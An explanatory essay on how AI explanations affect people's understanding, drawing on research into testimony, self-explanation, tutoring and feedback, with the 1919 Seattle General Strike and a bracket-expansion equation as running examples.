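# How AI explanations change the understanding of the people who receive them

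## What an explanation can change in the person who receives it

People now ask AI models to explain many things, such as why a proof works, what a scan result means, or how a law came about. Here, an explanation is any text or dialogue about why something is so or how to do something, with or without a recommended answer. After reading one, some people can reason better on their own, while others can do little more than repeat the model's selection of facts, its categories and its conclusion. Both effects often occur in the same conversation. Researchers in education, psychology, political communication and human-computer interaction have each studied part of this process, but they used different tests, and what their findings mean depends heavily on the test.

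In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) chose the Seattle General Strike of 1919 for their experiments on AI summaries, more or less because historians have documented it well and most people know nothing about it.

The strike began in the shipyards, where workers walked out on 21 January over a wage dispute with the United States Shipping Board, a federal agency, according to a University of Washington history. The employers offered the skilled mechanics a raise and the unskilled labourers nothing, hoping to split them, but the mechanics refused, according to the Alberta Labour History Institute's *The Seattle General Strike, February 6-10, 1919*. On 6 February, by the Seattle General Strike Project's count, 25,000 other union members joined the 35,000 shipyard workers already on strike, and a city of 315,000 people stopped working. Gold's *The Seattle General Strike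 of 1919* describes a wage grievance that grew into a showdown, which unions, businesses and federal agencies all treated as a test of labour's power after the war. Little more than a year after the Russian Revolution, many officials and newspapers saw the strike as an attempt to subvert American institutions.

An accurate answer can include all of this, but a chatbot that writes three paragraphs will lead with one part, mention another and leave out the rest.

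### Four changes

The answer can change which facts the person recalls, such as the month, the 65,000 workers and the shipyards. It can also change what she can work out about a different strike. In January 1919, about 15,000 harbour workers struck in New York. They suspended the strike within days, after President Wilson asked the War Labor Board to intervene. If she understands why the mechanics' refusal mattered, she can better judge whether the New York strike was likely to spread to other trades. She knows to ask whether the New York employers could have settled with one group separately, and whether anyone with authority over wages was willing to bargain, which she couldn't have learned from the Seattle dates.

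The answer may also change her opinion of strikes and which considerations seem relevant to her. Gold's strikers served food, supplied hospitals and kept the peace. An answer that emphasizes those details invites her to judge a strike by how the strikers treat the city, while one that emphasizes officials' alarm invites her to judge it by the danger to public order. Researchers use the term "framing" for selecting and emphasizing information in a way that makes some considerations count more than others, even when every stated fact is true.

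Framing can change what a reader thinks of first without changing her opinion, though the two effects are easy to confuse. After a chatbot explains strikes to her, she may be exactly as favourable to them as before. But when the nurses in her town walk out a year later, she thinks first about public order and only afterwards about pay. She may not realise that the chatbot influenced which came to mind first.

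### Understanding, and taking someone's word for it

The chatbot says the strike spread partly because of the mechanics' refusal, and the reader believes it. Suppose the claim is true and the source is reliable. Does she understand why the strike spread?

Many philosophers doubt that one person can simply pass understanding to another. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, traces this doubt to scholars of Plato such as Myles Burnyeat, who observed that a pupil can know from a teacher that certain propositions prove a theorem without seeing how they prove it. Burnyeat wrote that this seeing is "something one can only do for oneself". Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), clarifies the idea by describing understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and extend it to a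 similar case in which the facts differ. For example, if you understand that a heavy brick broke the window, you can infer that a raindrop would not have. If you understand the Seattle case, you can say what would probably have happened had the mechanics taken the money.

Understanding an explanation means being able to restate it, draw new conclusions from it, apply it to new cases and see when it fails. The last of these matters more than usual with AI, since the explanation may be wrong. Adoption is accepting a conclusion, or the selection of facts behind it, without being able to do these things. Philosophers still argue over what kind of abilities understanding involves. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, holds that they belong with ordinary factual knowledge and not with practical skills such as riding a bicycle. Researchers can test for these abilities without settling that dispute.

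Grimm himself thinks that philosophers have exaggerated the contrast between passing on facts and passing on understanding. He was waiting at Paddington Station in London when he heard over the loudspeaker that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, and he understood at once why it was late. In the same way, the single word "traffic" can explain why a friend is late, because the hearer already knows about roads and cars. Critics can reply that this understanding is very thin, but Grimm answers that a mild case of flu is still flu. He adds that plain facts also fail to get across when the hearer is unprepared. For example, someone who doesn't know the terms won't grasp the fact that phonemes can take variant allophones. The hearer always has some work to do, and how much depends on what she already knows.

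This seems right, and it makes explanations hard to grade just by reading them. A union organiser can understand a paragraph about the mechanics that a teenager only learns to repeat.

The reader's understanding also depends on what she does next. She might stop and write her own account of why the refusal mattered. Education researchers call it self-explanation when learners explain to themselves, while studying, why a step or fact holds. If her account is wrong, the chatbot can mark it wrong or supply the correct version. It can also give elaborated feedback, which explains why her version fails. Some models also show a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text they produce before the answer, which gives her more text to follow or simply to trust.

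Believing what others say is a legitimate way to learn, though. Nobody can now watch Seattle stop work, and almost everything people know of history, science and one another comes from testimony, the philosophers' word for what others tell us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main disagreement. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, from sources other than testimony, to think a speaker reliable. Their opponents hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has grounds for doubt. Suppose a traveller abroad asks a passer-by the way to her hotel and believes the answer. She seems entitled to believe it despite knowing nothing about the passer-by, which is a problem for reductionists. But the opposing rule risks gullibility, since it would also let her believe any anonymous blogger.

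*On trusting chatbots*, by Magnus, surveys how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. Part of the difficulty is that a language model's wrong answers can be as fluent and convincing as its right ones, whereas a friend who knows labour history often sounds less sure of herself on chemistry. Even so, it is sensible to check a date with a chatbot that has a good record on dates, and doing so requires no deeper understanding of the date. Relying on a chatbot for opinions is harder to justify. According to the encyclopedia, it is uncontroversial that a friend's word can justify believing that a taco truck is open, but much less clear that it can justify believing that eating the meat is wrong. A single chatbot answer can contain both kinds of claim, such as "the strike began on 6 February" and "the strike was justified".

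### What agreement cannot show

One reader of the Seattle answer might follow the reasoning about the mechanics, while another skims it and trusts it. If they are asked why the strike spread while the chatbot is still open, both will give the right answer, and both will say they agree with the chatbot. As long as the explanation is correct and available, understanding and adoption produce the same behaviour, so a larger sample will not distinguish them.

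Well before chatbots, the educational psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished in *Partners in Cognition* between the effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, and the effects *of* it, which remain when she works without it. For example, a pianist who can play in time with a metronome may not keep time once it stops. Yan, Greiff and colleagues complain in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2025) that research on AI in education keeps confusing the two. They cite a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies to test whether ChatGPT improves learning and reported a large average gain in performance. According to the blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026), nine of the 51 studies behind that estimate let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they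 could, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Much of the gain may therefore reflect students' use of ChatGPT during the assessment rather than what they learned.

Different tests pick up different changes.

| Measure | In the Seattle case | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | Chatbot closed: who struck first, and over what? | Facts recalled |
| Delayed test | New questions a week or two later | Whether the change lasts |
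| Transfer problem | The terms on offer in another strike: will other unions join? | Reasoning about a new case |
| Planted error | A version in which the mechanics take the raise and this unites the unions | Checking, as against following |
| Opinion scale, before and after | "Strikes do more harm than good", from 0 to 100 | Change of opinion |
| Rival account | A second accurate text that stresses revolutionary feeling | Whether she can weigh one account against another |

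In an unaided test, a person who has used an AI works without it, but the test's designers still have to decide which other sources to allow. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes how to test people who have used AI to check claims. He points out that a test with ordinary web search and a test with no sources measure different capabilities. He also asks for new items, because the old ones may only measure memory for the correction, and for a delay, for example of 7 to 14 days, so that researchers don't mistake recent memory for learning. A delay of a week or two still cannot show what a person will remember for months.

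Transfer means using what one has learned on problems that differ from those one practised. Trattner grades the difference by domain and by the kind of evidence involved. For someone who learned from a shipyard strike, another shipyard strike would be near transfer. A consumer boycott, in which people must also decide whether to join at some personal sacrifice, would be far transfer. A person may well manage near transfer but fail at far transfer.

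Planted errors address over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. The study *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) treats explanations as one of the features of an answer that shape it. <br>

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used objective questions, so the researchers could tell good advice from bad. Over-reliance can be observed only when the assistant is sometimes wrong, so Trattner recommends varying whether the advice is correct, independently of how hard the question is, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the Seattle version with the error, a reader who follows the reasoning should notice that a separate raise would have divided the workers. If she misses this and keeps making the same kind of mistake without the chatbot, she has an acquired bias, a systematic error that a person picks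 up from an AI and repeats without it. Tests with planted errors most closely resemble the work of a supervisor, a person whose judgement of a model's output is used to approve, correct or train the model.

Opinion scales need more careful interpretation. The answer's tone may have swayed a reader who moves ten points towards the strikers, or she may have learned something relevant that gave her a good reason to change her mind. Showing her a rival account can help researchers tell which happened. If she only adopted the first answer, she will probably either keep it or swap it for the second, depending on which source she trusts more. If she understood it, she can name a fact that would help decide between the two. To study framing, a researcher can also ask readers an open question, such as what they would want to know about a strike before judging it, and compare the lists they write after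 different answers.

Trust in the chatbot, satisfaction with it and willingness to use it again are also worth recording. Trattner treats them as separate from learning, and a study that reports only these should not be read as evidence of learning. A person's sense of having understood is different from both.

### Comparing groups, and the size of a difference

Even a good test needs something to compare the scores with. People who ask chatbots about labour history probably differ from people who do not in curiosity, free time or schooling, and any of these differences could raise their scores. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who reads the explanation and who joins a control group that does something else, so the two groups differ only by chance before the reading. These chance differences tend to be smaller in larger groups. If many people drop out, and more from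 one group than the other, the comparison becomes less reliable.

The meaning of a result depends on what the control group does. In an invented example from Trattner, people judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no extra practice. The AI group does ten percentage points better than people who had no extra practice, but no better than people who practised by themselves. A headline could accurately report either comparison.

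Studies score their tests on different scales, so researchers convert differences into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The effect size, often written *d*, is

d = (average of the explanation group − average of the control group) ÷ SD

Suppose the control group averages 12 out of 20 on the Seattle test, the explanation group averages 13, and the standard deviation (SD) is 4. Then d is 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a median learner from the 50th to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.5 SD to about the 69th. Among the control students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a difference of one SD in college grades was associated with a difference of about 0.22 SD on the test. An effect of 0.2 is therefore about as large as the gap on that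 test between a student with average grades and one whose grades are better than those of five in six students. One weakness of measuring gains in SDs is that the same one-point gain looks bigger in a group whose scores are close together.

Every estimate is also uncertain, and researchers usually report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A result is called "non-significant" when its interval includes zero. An estimate of 0.05 SD with an interval from −0.25 to 0.35 is non-significant, but it is compatible with both a useful gain and a real loss. Readers often mistake such a result for proof that nothing happened. To show that two ways of explaining work equally well, a researcher has to specify in advance the largest difference, in either direction, that would not matter, and then collect enough data for the whole interval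 to fit within those limits.

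## Tutoring research: being told compared with working it out

When students learn mathematics or computing in small groups, those who give detailed explanations tend to do well, while those who receive them often gain little. Webb found this pattern in 1989 across 19 published studies, as Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) recount in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of tutors' own learning and found that the tutors got better at the subject in 33 of them, according to Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) in *Learning from human tutoring*.

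Stronger students probably volunteer more explanations, so Webb's correlations can't show that explaining causes learning. But they do cast doubt on the common view of teaching, that if someone who understands explains well, the listener will understand too. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested that view by changing who explains.

### Explaining to oneself

One physics textbook has a worked example (a problem with its solution written out) about a block hanging from three strings. The solution treats the knot where the strings meet as "the body" without explaining why. The knot works because it is at rest and all three forces act on it, so they must cancel, which gives the equation. A student who misses this can copy the solution but may not be able to solve a similar problem in which three ropes hold down a balloon.

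In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked eight students to talk aloud as they read three such examples line by line. The students then solved 12 problems resembling the examples and seven harder ones from the end of the chapter. The four highest scorers averaged 82%, and the other four averaged 46%. While reading, the highest scorers had produced about 15 explanations per example, and the others about three.

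Before studying the examples, the better four and the other four could state the same number of parts of Newton's laws, 5.5 out of 12 on average. The better four then added three new parts while explaining the examples to themselves, and the others added almost none. The better four also noticed more of their own difficulties. They remarked nine times per example that they had failed to understand something, while the others did so about once. Three of the better four stopped at the line about the knot, and none of the others did.

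Still, this study had eight participants, whom the researchers sorted by their results, so the good students may have explained more because they were already good students. In the 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues therefore prompted some learners to explain and not others. They gave 24 eighth-graders a passage of 101 sentences on the circulation of the blood. Fourteen had to say what each sentence meant after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice. The prompted pupils' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve, which the passage doesn't explain.

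The pupils' comments show where such answers come from. The passage says that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the body. One pupil added that the septum is like a wall, so that the blood "doesn't get mixed up". She inferred this from what she knew about walls, and a person needs to know it to see why a hole in the septum is harmful. The passage gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it described. Chi and colleagues argue that authors can't fill all these gaps, because a text that spelled out every connection would be absurdly long.

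The experiment has a serious weakness, though. The prompted pupils studied for 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the rereaders for 1 hour 6 minutes, so the extra hour may explain the result.

The argument about gaps is also weaker now that a chatbot can supply any missing connection on request. If self-explanation helps only because it adds information, learners might as well read that information. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of the added content from the effect of producing it. In the preliminary results, ready-made explanations were less effective than students' own.

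Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons covering 5,917 learners and found that learners prompted to self-explain scored 0.55 SD higher than those without prompts. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results by type of study.

| Comparisons in which... | Advantage of self-explaining (SD) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| the other group got no extra explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
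| the other group got a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| the other group used another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| self-explainers took longer | 0.72 | 16 |
| both groups took equally long | 0.41 | 5 |

People who produced their own explanation did better than people who read one by 0.35 SD, a useful difference, though the estimate is based on six comparisons. Their advantage over people who had no explanation was almost twice as large, so reading a good explanation probably provides a fair share of the benefit. The two figures come from different studies, so this comparison is rough.

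Study time also remains a problem, because in 47 of the 69 comparisons the researchers didn't report whether one group had studied longer. When McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2013) gave the comparison group extra problems to fill the time, the advantage of self-explaining mostly disappeared. A newer trial, Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, is more favourable to self-explaining. In it, 92 adults practised calculus for exactly an hour. Those who wrote explanations and got a language model's feedback on them finished 17 problems on average, against 59 for those who only practised, yet both groups improved equally overall. The explainers also scored 12 percentage points higher on new questions about whether a problem gave enough information to solve it. Since the feedback came with the explaining, the trial doesn't show which of them helped.

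Researchers who specialise in self-explanation are cautious about its benefits. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found small to moderate gains immediately after the lesson, but they were less confident about gains in ordinary classrooms. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) reports a growing number of studies in which prompts to self-explain improved some aspects of learning and made others worse. Self-explanation usually helps, but it isn't always more effective than spending the same amount of time on practice.

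### When tutors stop explaining

Unlike a textbook, a tutor can explain exactly what this student has missed. If explanations from outside work anywhere, they should work here.

Chi and colleagues compared these two approaches in 2001 with students who were reading a text about the heart. In the first study, tutors taught as they liked and did most of the talking. In the second, the researchers told tutors to prompt the students without explaining anything or saying whether an answer was right. This time the students did most of the talking, and they learned just as much. They had longer and deeper exchanges with the tutor and read more of the text on their own, although weak readers got less out of the reading.

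The experiment suggests that a tutor's spoken explanation added little to a decent text plus some prompting, though it does not prove the two kinds of tutoring equal. Nor does it show that students can do without explanations, since these students had one in the text.

Timing may be one reason. In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (2003), VanLehn, Siler and colleagues searched about 125 hours of expert physics tutoring for moments when students learned something. They found that students rarely learned unless they had reached an impasse, for example by making a mistake and realising it. Explanations sometimes helped at an impasse, but otherwise what the tutor said hardly mattered.

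Tutors can also explain the wrong things. Chi analysed 2,592 lines of one student's sessions from the same project and found seven misconceptions, such as confusing mass with weight. The student overcame two of them. In one problem the student was visibly confused six times, and the tutor ignored the confusion five of those times. He kept to his plan of teaching how to draw and add up forces, often explaining at length.

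*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments on whether students learn physics better from a tutor who responds to them than from a text. The experiments compared written texts with human tutors, who spoke or typed, and with two conversational computer tutors. All students covered the same content. Dialogue was clearly more effective when beginners studied material meant for people who had already taken college physics. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue had no reliable advantage over the texts.

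VanLehn and colleagues illustrate why level matters with the example of a tutor who asks how many chambers the heart has and a student who replies, "What's a chamber?" That student would have been lost from the first sentence of a lecture, but one who knew the word would have learned just as much by reading. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, tutoring usually beat just reading or listening, but it usually didn't beat reading combined with solving problems or answering questions, so much of what a conversation adds may be that it makes the student do something.

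Educators long believed that a good human tutor raised scores by about 2 standard deviations (SD), and that intelligent tutoring systems, programs that respond to each step of a student's work, raised them by about 1 SD. In a 2011 review, VanLehn estimated the effects at 0.79 SD for human tutors and 0.76 SD for the programs, both compared with no tutoring. *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) cites his work for the view that guidance on individual steps helps make these programs effective. Most of the programs couldn't hold a free conversation, so fluent talk can't have produced their results.

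### One equation, and how much to say

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The full solution takes three lines:

3x − 12 = 2x + 5

x − 12 = 5

x = 17

Chi and Wylie's ICAP scale (2014) classifies learning by what the learner does with a solution. Its four categories, from most learning to least, are interactive, constructive, active and passive.

- **Passive:** She reads the three lines.
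- **Active:** She copies them out, or underlines the 12. She has handled the material but added nothing to it.
- **Constructive:** She writes that three lots of "x minus 4" fall short of three x's by three fours, which makes 12. The solution didn't contain that sentence.
- **Interactive:** She expands the bracket to 3x − 4, and a partner suggests trying x = 10. The bracket gives 18 and her version gives 26, so she proposes that the 3 must multiply the 4 too. The partner asks what would happen with −3 in front, and she works it out. Each of them builds on what the other has said.

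By this standard, a student who keeps typing "ok, next" to a chatbot is in a conversation but is hardly more than passive. Choosing an explanation from a list also falls short of constructing one, and in Chen's calculus trial, people who picked explanations from a menu did no better than those who only practised. The evidence for the top step, interactive learning, is weaker. In the 2007 physics experiments, dialogue did not beat texts pitched at the right level, as it should have if interactive learning were always best. An activity can also rank high on the scale even if what the student constructs is false.

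A tutor has to decide how much to tell a student, a problem Koedinger and Aleven (2007) named the assistance dilemma. Giving information prevents errors but may leave the student with nothing to think about, while withholding it makes her think but may leave her stuck or wrong.

1. The tutor says nothing. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, arrives neatly at x = 9 and carries the same mistake into the next ten problems.
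2. The tutor tells her to multiply out the bracket. Now she knows what to do, but she may still do it wrongly.
3. The tutor says that the 3 multiplies the 4 as well. She gets the line right without having to find out why.
4. The tutor writes 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 for her. Only the collecting of terms is left, which she may have been able to do already.

Each option makes this equation easier and leaves her less to work out. The best choice depends on what she could have found for herself, which the tutor can only guess from what she has written so far. The best choice can also change from one line to the next. If she has collected terms correctly twenty times, she needs no explanation at the second line.

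Koedinger and Aleven left open how to balance telling students things with letting them work things out. A later framework by Koedinger and colleagues, which Chen uses, gives a partial answer by separating ideas students need to understand from routines they need to do quickly. It is worth explaining to oneself why the 3 also multiplies the 4, whereas collecting terms mainly takes practice.

### When telling works

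A student who has never seen anyone expand a bracket has little to explain to herself. She could try things at random, but the search would take up most of her attention and teach her little about brackets. This is the main argument for worked examples, which Sweller and Cooper made in 1985 using algebra problems. Students who studied written-out solutions learned to solve similar equations faster, and with fewer errors, than students who practised solving equations unaided. But the gains were narrow. In 1989, Chi and colleagues cited Sweller and Cooper among several researchers who found that students often failed once a problem differed slightly from the example. Worked examples help a beginner get started, and the self-explanation studies are largely about what she has to do next to learn more from them.

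A worked example that helps a beginner can hold back someone more advanced, which Kalyuga and colleagues call the expertise reversal effect. In one of their experiments, trade apprentices learned to write programs for electrical control circuits. At first, those who studied worked examples did better, but as they gained experience, solving problems became more effective. Kalyuga and colleagues think that experienced learners waste effort matching the explanation to what they already know. Help that works in the first week of a course may therefore need to be withdrawn a few weeks later.

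Telling can also work very well after the right preparation. In "A Time for Telling" (1998), Schwartz and Bransford had some psychology students look for patterns in simplified data from classic memory experiments, while others summarised a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard the same lecture. When later asked to predict the results of a new experiment, the students who had worked on the data did much better. But students who worked on the data and never heard the lecture did poorly, because they needed someone to tell them what the patterns meant. This resembles what VanLehn and colleagues observed in physics tutoring, except that here the teachers created the need for an explanation instead of waiting for the student to get stuck.

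In 2008, Wittwer and Renkl reviewed why explanations from teachers and textbooks often help less than expected. They argued that an explanation should fit what the learner already knows, focus on principles rather than just list steps, relate to what the learner is doing at the time, and leave some of the thinking to the learner. In their 2010 meta-analysis of 21 experiments, adding explanations to worked examples brought very little benefit on average. The explanations helped more with concepts than with procedures. In the six studies where the comparison group had to explain the examples to themselves, the added explanations made no detectable difference.

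Whether learners benefit from combining their own explanations with ready-made ones seems to depend on the order. Schworm and Renkl (2006) prompted learners to explain examples to themselves and let some of them call up a ready-made explanation whenever they wanted. Those who had this option learned less, apparently because they put less effort into their own explanations. In high-school biology, Cho and Jonassen (2012) asked some students to write an explanation first and then compare it with a ready-made one. These students did better than those who only wrote an explanation or only read one.

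### What to expect from an AI explanation

A student might paste 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 into a chatbot and get a three-line solution with a clear paragraph about brackets. These tutoring findings predict quite different results from that same paragraph.

The paragraph should help if brackets are new to her, especially if she solves a similar equation straight afterwards. It should help more if she has already tried the equation, got 9, put 9 back in and found that 15 doesn't equal 23, because she then has a question that the paragraph answers. If she could have tried but didn't, she will probably follow and agree with every line but still write 5x − 2 the next time she expands 5(x − 2). If she already expands brackets every day, reading the paragraph wastes her time.

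The explanation should show why the 3 multiplies the 4, in terms the student knows, and stop before solving the next equation for her. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot also lets her ask what a word means. Based on the 2007 experiments, this should help most when the material is too hard for the reader, as when a patient reads a scan report, and least when a well-chosen text would be enough.

By default, a chatbot gives a complete answer at once, whether or not the person has tried to work it out. Schworm and Renkl's learners did worse in a similar arrangement, where a finished explanation was always available. Being able to chat about the material doesn't solve this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of tutors built on language models, concludes that the benefits depend on how the teaching is structured and how much learners engage with it. It mentions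 one conversational tutor that engaged students more than reading did but had no significant short-term advantage in learning.

Almost all of this research used correct explanations. A student who stops to ask why each line holds is more likely to catch a wrong one, as the stronger physics students caught the line about the knot. But she could also invent a reason why the wrong line is right. If the chatbot had written 3x − 4 and asked her to explain the step, she might have decided that the 3 belongs only to the x, and believed it more firmly because she had worked it out herself.

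## Feedback research: when explaining an error helps

A student who believes that 3(x − 4) equals 3x − 4 needs to find out that she is wrong. Feedback is information about how well someone has done or understood something, and it can come from a teacher, a book, a chatbot or the learner's own check. Hattie and Timperley point out in *The Power of Feedback* (2007) that feedback comes after the student has had some teaching and tried something herself.

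### From a wrong answer to a better method

Suppose she is solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 again. She first commits to an answer, x = 9. Then a chatbot marks it wrong, or she puts 9 back into the equation and finds that the two sides don't match. She goes back through her lines to find the cause until she suspects the bracket. Finally, she may change only her answer, to 17, or she may change her method and multiply both terms in every bracket from then on. Only changing her method will help her expand 5(x − 2).

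An explanation usually arrives while the student is looking for the cause of her error. If the chatbot writes that the 3 multiplies the 4 as well, she can stop looking. This is the assistance dilemma again. If she was two minutes away from finding the mistake, the explanation has replaced the search that might have taught her to find the next one. Hattie and Timperley regard the skill of detecting one's own errors as very powerful, because a student who has it can give herself feedback.

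According to Hattie and Timperley, feedback works best when it addresses a faulty interpretation, and a student who has no idea what brackets are for needs more teaching instead. Students can also respond to a gap between their work and the goal without learning anything, for example by giving up the goal or deciding that a lower mark is good enough.

### Feedback that makes people do worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 131 studies, many of them outside classrooms, with 12,652 participants in total. Feedback raised performance by 0.38 SD on average, but about a third of the effects were negative.

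Kluger and DeNisi explain this by what people think about after they receive feedback, which may be the task, how hard they are trying, or themselves. The closer their attention comes to themselves, the less the feedback helps. For example, a student who reads "wrong again" may start wondering whether she is stupid instead of thinking about the brackets.

Some of the breakdowns that Hattie and Timperley reproduce from this meta-analysis fit the theory well. Feedback raised performance by 0.47 SD when it posed little threat to self-esteem, but by only 0.08 SD when the threat was serious. Feedback with praise had an effect of 0.09 SD, compared with 0.34 SD without it. The theory less easily explains why the effect was 0.55 SD on simple tasks but 0.03 SD on very complex ones. Kluger and DeNisi wrote that the influence of the task was still poorly understood. This gap matters for AI explanations,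 since people often turn to a chatbot because a task is complex.

Hattie and Timperley built on this work and sorted feedback into four levels. Feedback about the task tells the student that 9 is wrong and 17 is right. Feedback about the process addresses how she worked out her answer, for example by pointing out that a number in front of a bracket multiplies every term inside. Feedback about self-regulation gets her to monitor her own work, perhaps by suggesting she put each answer back into the equation before moving on. Feedback about the self tells her that she is a natural at algebra.

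"The Power of Feedback" (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) argues that comments about the student herself help least, while comments about process and self-regulation help most with deeper understanding. Feedback on the task can also help a great deal if the student can use it to improve her method, but Hattie and Timperley think this happens too rarely. In a 1998 study by Thompson, for instance, students improved on the questions for which they had received feedback but did not apply what they had learned to other questions. Combining advice on the work with comments about the student can also make the advice less effective. Ruth Butler found in 1988 that students learned from written comments alone, but not from praise or from comments that came with a mark.

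An explanation can belong to either of the first two levels. "The second term should be 12, because 3 times 4 is 12" gives a reason for this line only. A student could accept it, correct the line and still believe that the number outside a bracket normally multiplies only the first term.

### How much to say about a mistake

In 2007, Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of feedback at 0.79 SD, a figure that has been widely quoted. For *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020), Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie went back to the original studies behind earlier reviews, removing duplicates and studies with missing data or no connection to education. The remaining 435 studies, with more than 61,000 participants, gave a lower average of 0.55 SD, which fell to 0.48 once they excluded extreme values. Some of those values were implausibly large, such as two effects of more than 10 SD reported in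 an earlier review of music as a reward. Even 0.48 may be a little high, since studies with a control group averaged 0.42 and dissertations, which are more likely to be published even when results disappoint, averaged 0.36.

The effects varied a lot, and 17% were negative. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. Rewards and punishments, which contain almost none, had an average effect of 0.24 SD. Corrective feedback, such as marking an answer wrong and giving the right one, had an effect of 0.46. What they call high-information feedback had an effect of 0.99, though this figure is based on 42 of nearly a thousand effects.

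Feedback counted as high-information only if it included something about how learners regulate themselves, such as monitoring their attention or motivation, in addition to the correction. The 0.99 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of explaining why an answer is wrong, and it doesn't show that longer explanations are better.

A meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues (2023) comes closer to isolating it. The 61 studies it includes cover feedback in digital learning environments, such as tutoring programs and educational games. Feedback raised achievement by 0.44 SD compared with no feedback, according to EdCentral, an education website. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026) lists the results by type of feedback. The table adds what each type might look like for the student who wrote x = 9.

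| Type of feedback | Example | Effect (SD) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | "Wrong." | 0.23 | 7 |
| Correct answer | "Wrong. x = 17." | 0.36 | 12 |
| Elaborated | "The 3 multiplies the 4 as well, so the bracket gives 3x − 12." | 0.69 | 14 |
| Metacognitive | "How could you check whether 9 is right?" | 0.52 | 7 |

Elaborated feedback had almost twice the effect of the correct answer alone, which is good evidence that reasons help. Metacognitive feedback, which prompts learners to think about how they are working, also did well without supplying the reason. But the rows come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough. Studies that mixed several types of feedback averaged only 0.37, so the effects of different types evidently don't add up when they are combined. Feedback that adapted to the individual learner did no better than feedback that didn't (0.37 against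 0.46, a difference that may be due to chance). These older systems offer little support for the idea, often put forward by developers, that personalisation is the main advantage of AI feedback.

Explanations can also help less than the correct answer alone. In an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues (1985), which Hattie and Timperley describe, students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Some then saw only the correct answer. Others saw increasingly elaborate feedback, which discussed the four incorrect options, used sentences from the passage to explain why an option was wrong, and identified the part of the passage that contained the answer. Students who saw only the answer did better afterwards. Kulhavy and colleagues suspected that reading about the wrong options had made them easier to remember, or that students had skimmed the extra text because it seemed irrelevant.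 Students who had been confident in their answers used every version of the feedback well.

At most one of those four wrong options was the student's answer, so most of the extra text explained mistakes she hadn't made. The finding is compatible with Cai's if feedback helps by explaining the student's particular error. A chatbot that responds to x = 9 by listing five common algebra mistakes is closer to Kulhavy's long version than to the third row of the table.

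Precise feedback can also remove the need to think about the method. Simmons and Cope (1993) watched students rotate an on-screen "turtle" in the programming language Logo. When the feedback after each attempt was too specific, trial and error worked well enough that students didn't learn to build up an estimate of the angle in successive steps. With less feedback, they began to use strategies that took in more of the problem.

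It is less certain how long the benefits last. A 1995 review of computer-based teaching by Azevedo and Bernard found that feedback had an average effect of 0.80 SD on immediate tests and 0.35 SD on later ones. Researchers also don't always distinguish between correcting an earlier answer and answering a new question. Wisniewski and colleagues wanted to compare studies by how they measured the outcome, but couldn't because they lacked usable information.

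### Feedback written by AI

The distinction between correcting an error and learning from it matters more when the feedback comes from a language model, because the model can write a correction that the student can paste into her draft. Her second draft may then be better because of the model's changes, even though her own ability hasn't improved.

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students who received AI feedback scored 0.25 SD higher than those who received human feedback, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). Kaliisa and colleagues take this to suggest that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. The interval is also compatible with a clear advantage or a slight disadvantage for AI, and results varied widely between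 studies. The pooled outcome, "learning performance", could cover both redrafted essays and exams, so the average doesn't show which improved.

Feedback from AI and from teachers can differ even if the average effects don't. Kaliisa and colleagues describe a study by Guo and Wang (2024) that compared comments by ChatGPT and by Chinese teachers of English on similar student essays. ChatGPT wrote more, and a larger share of its feedback was instructions and praise, while the teachers more often gave information or asked questions. The evidence on praise and on leaving students something to find suggests that the teachers' approach is better for learning, but the study did not compare what students learned.

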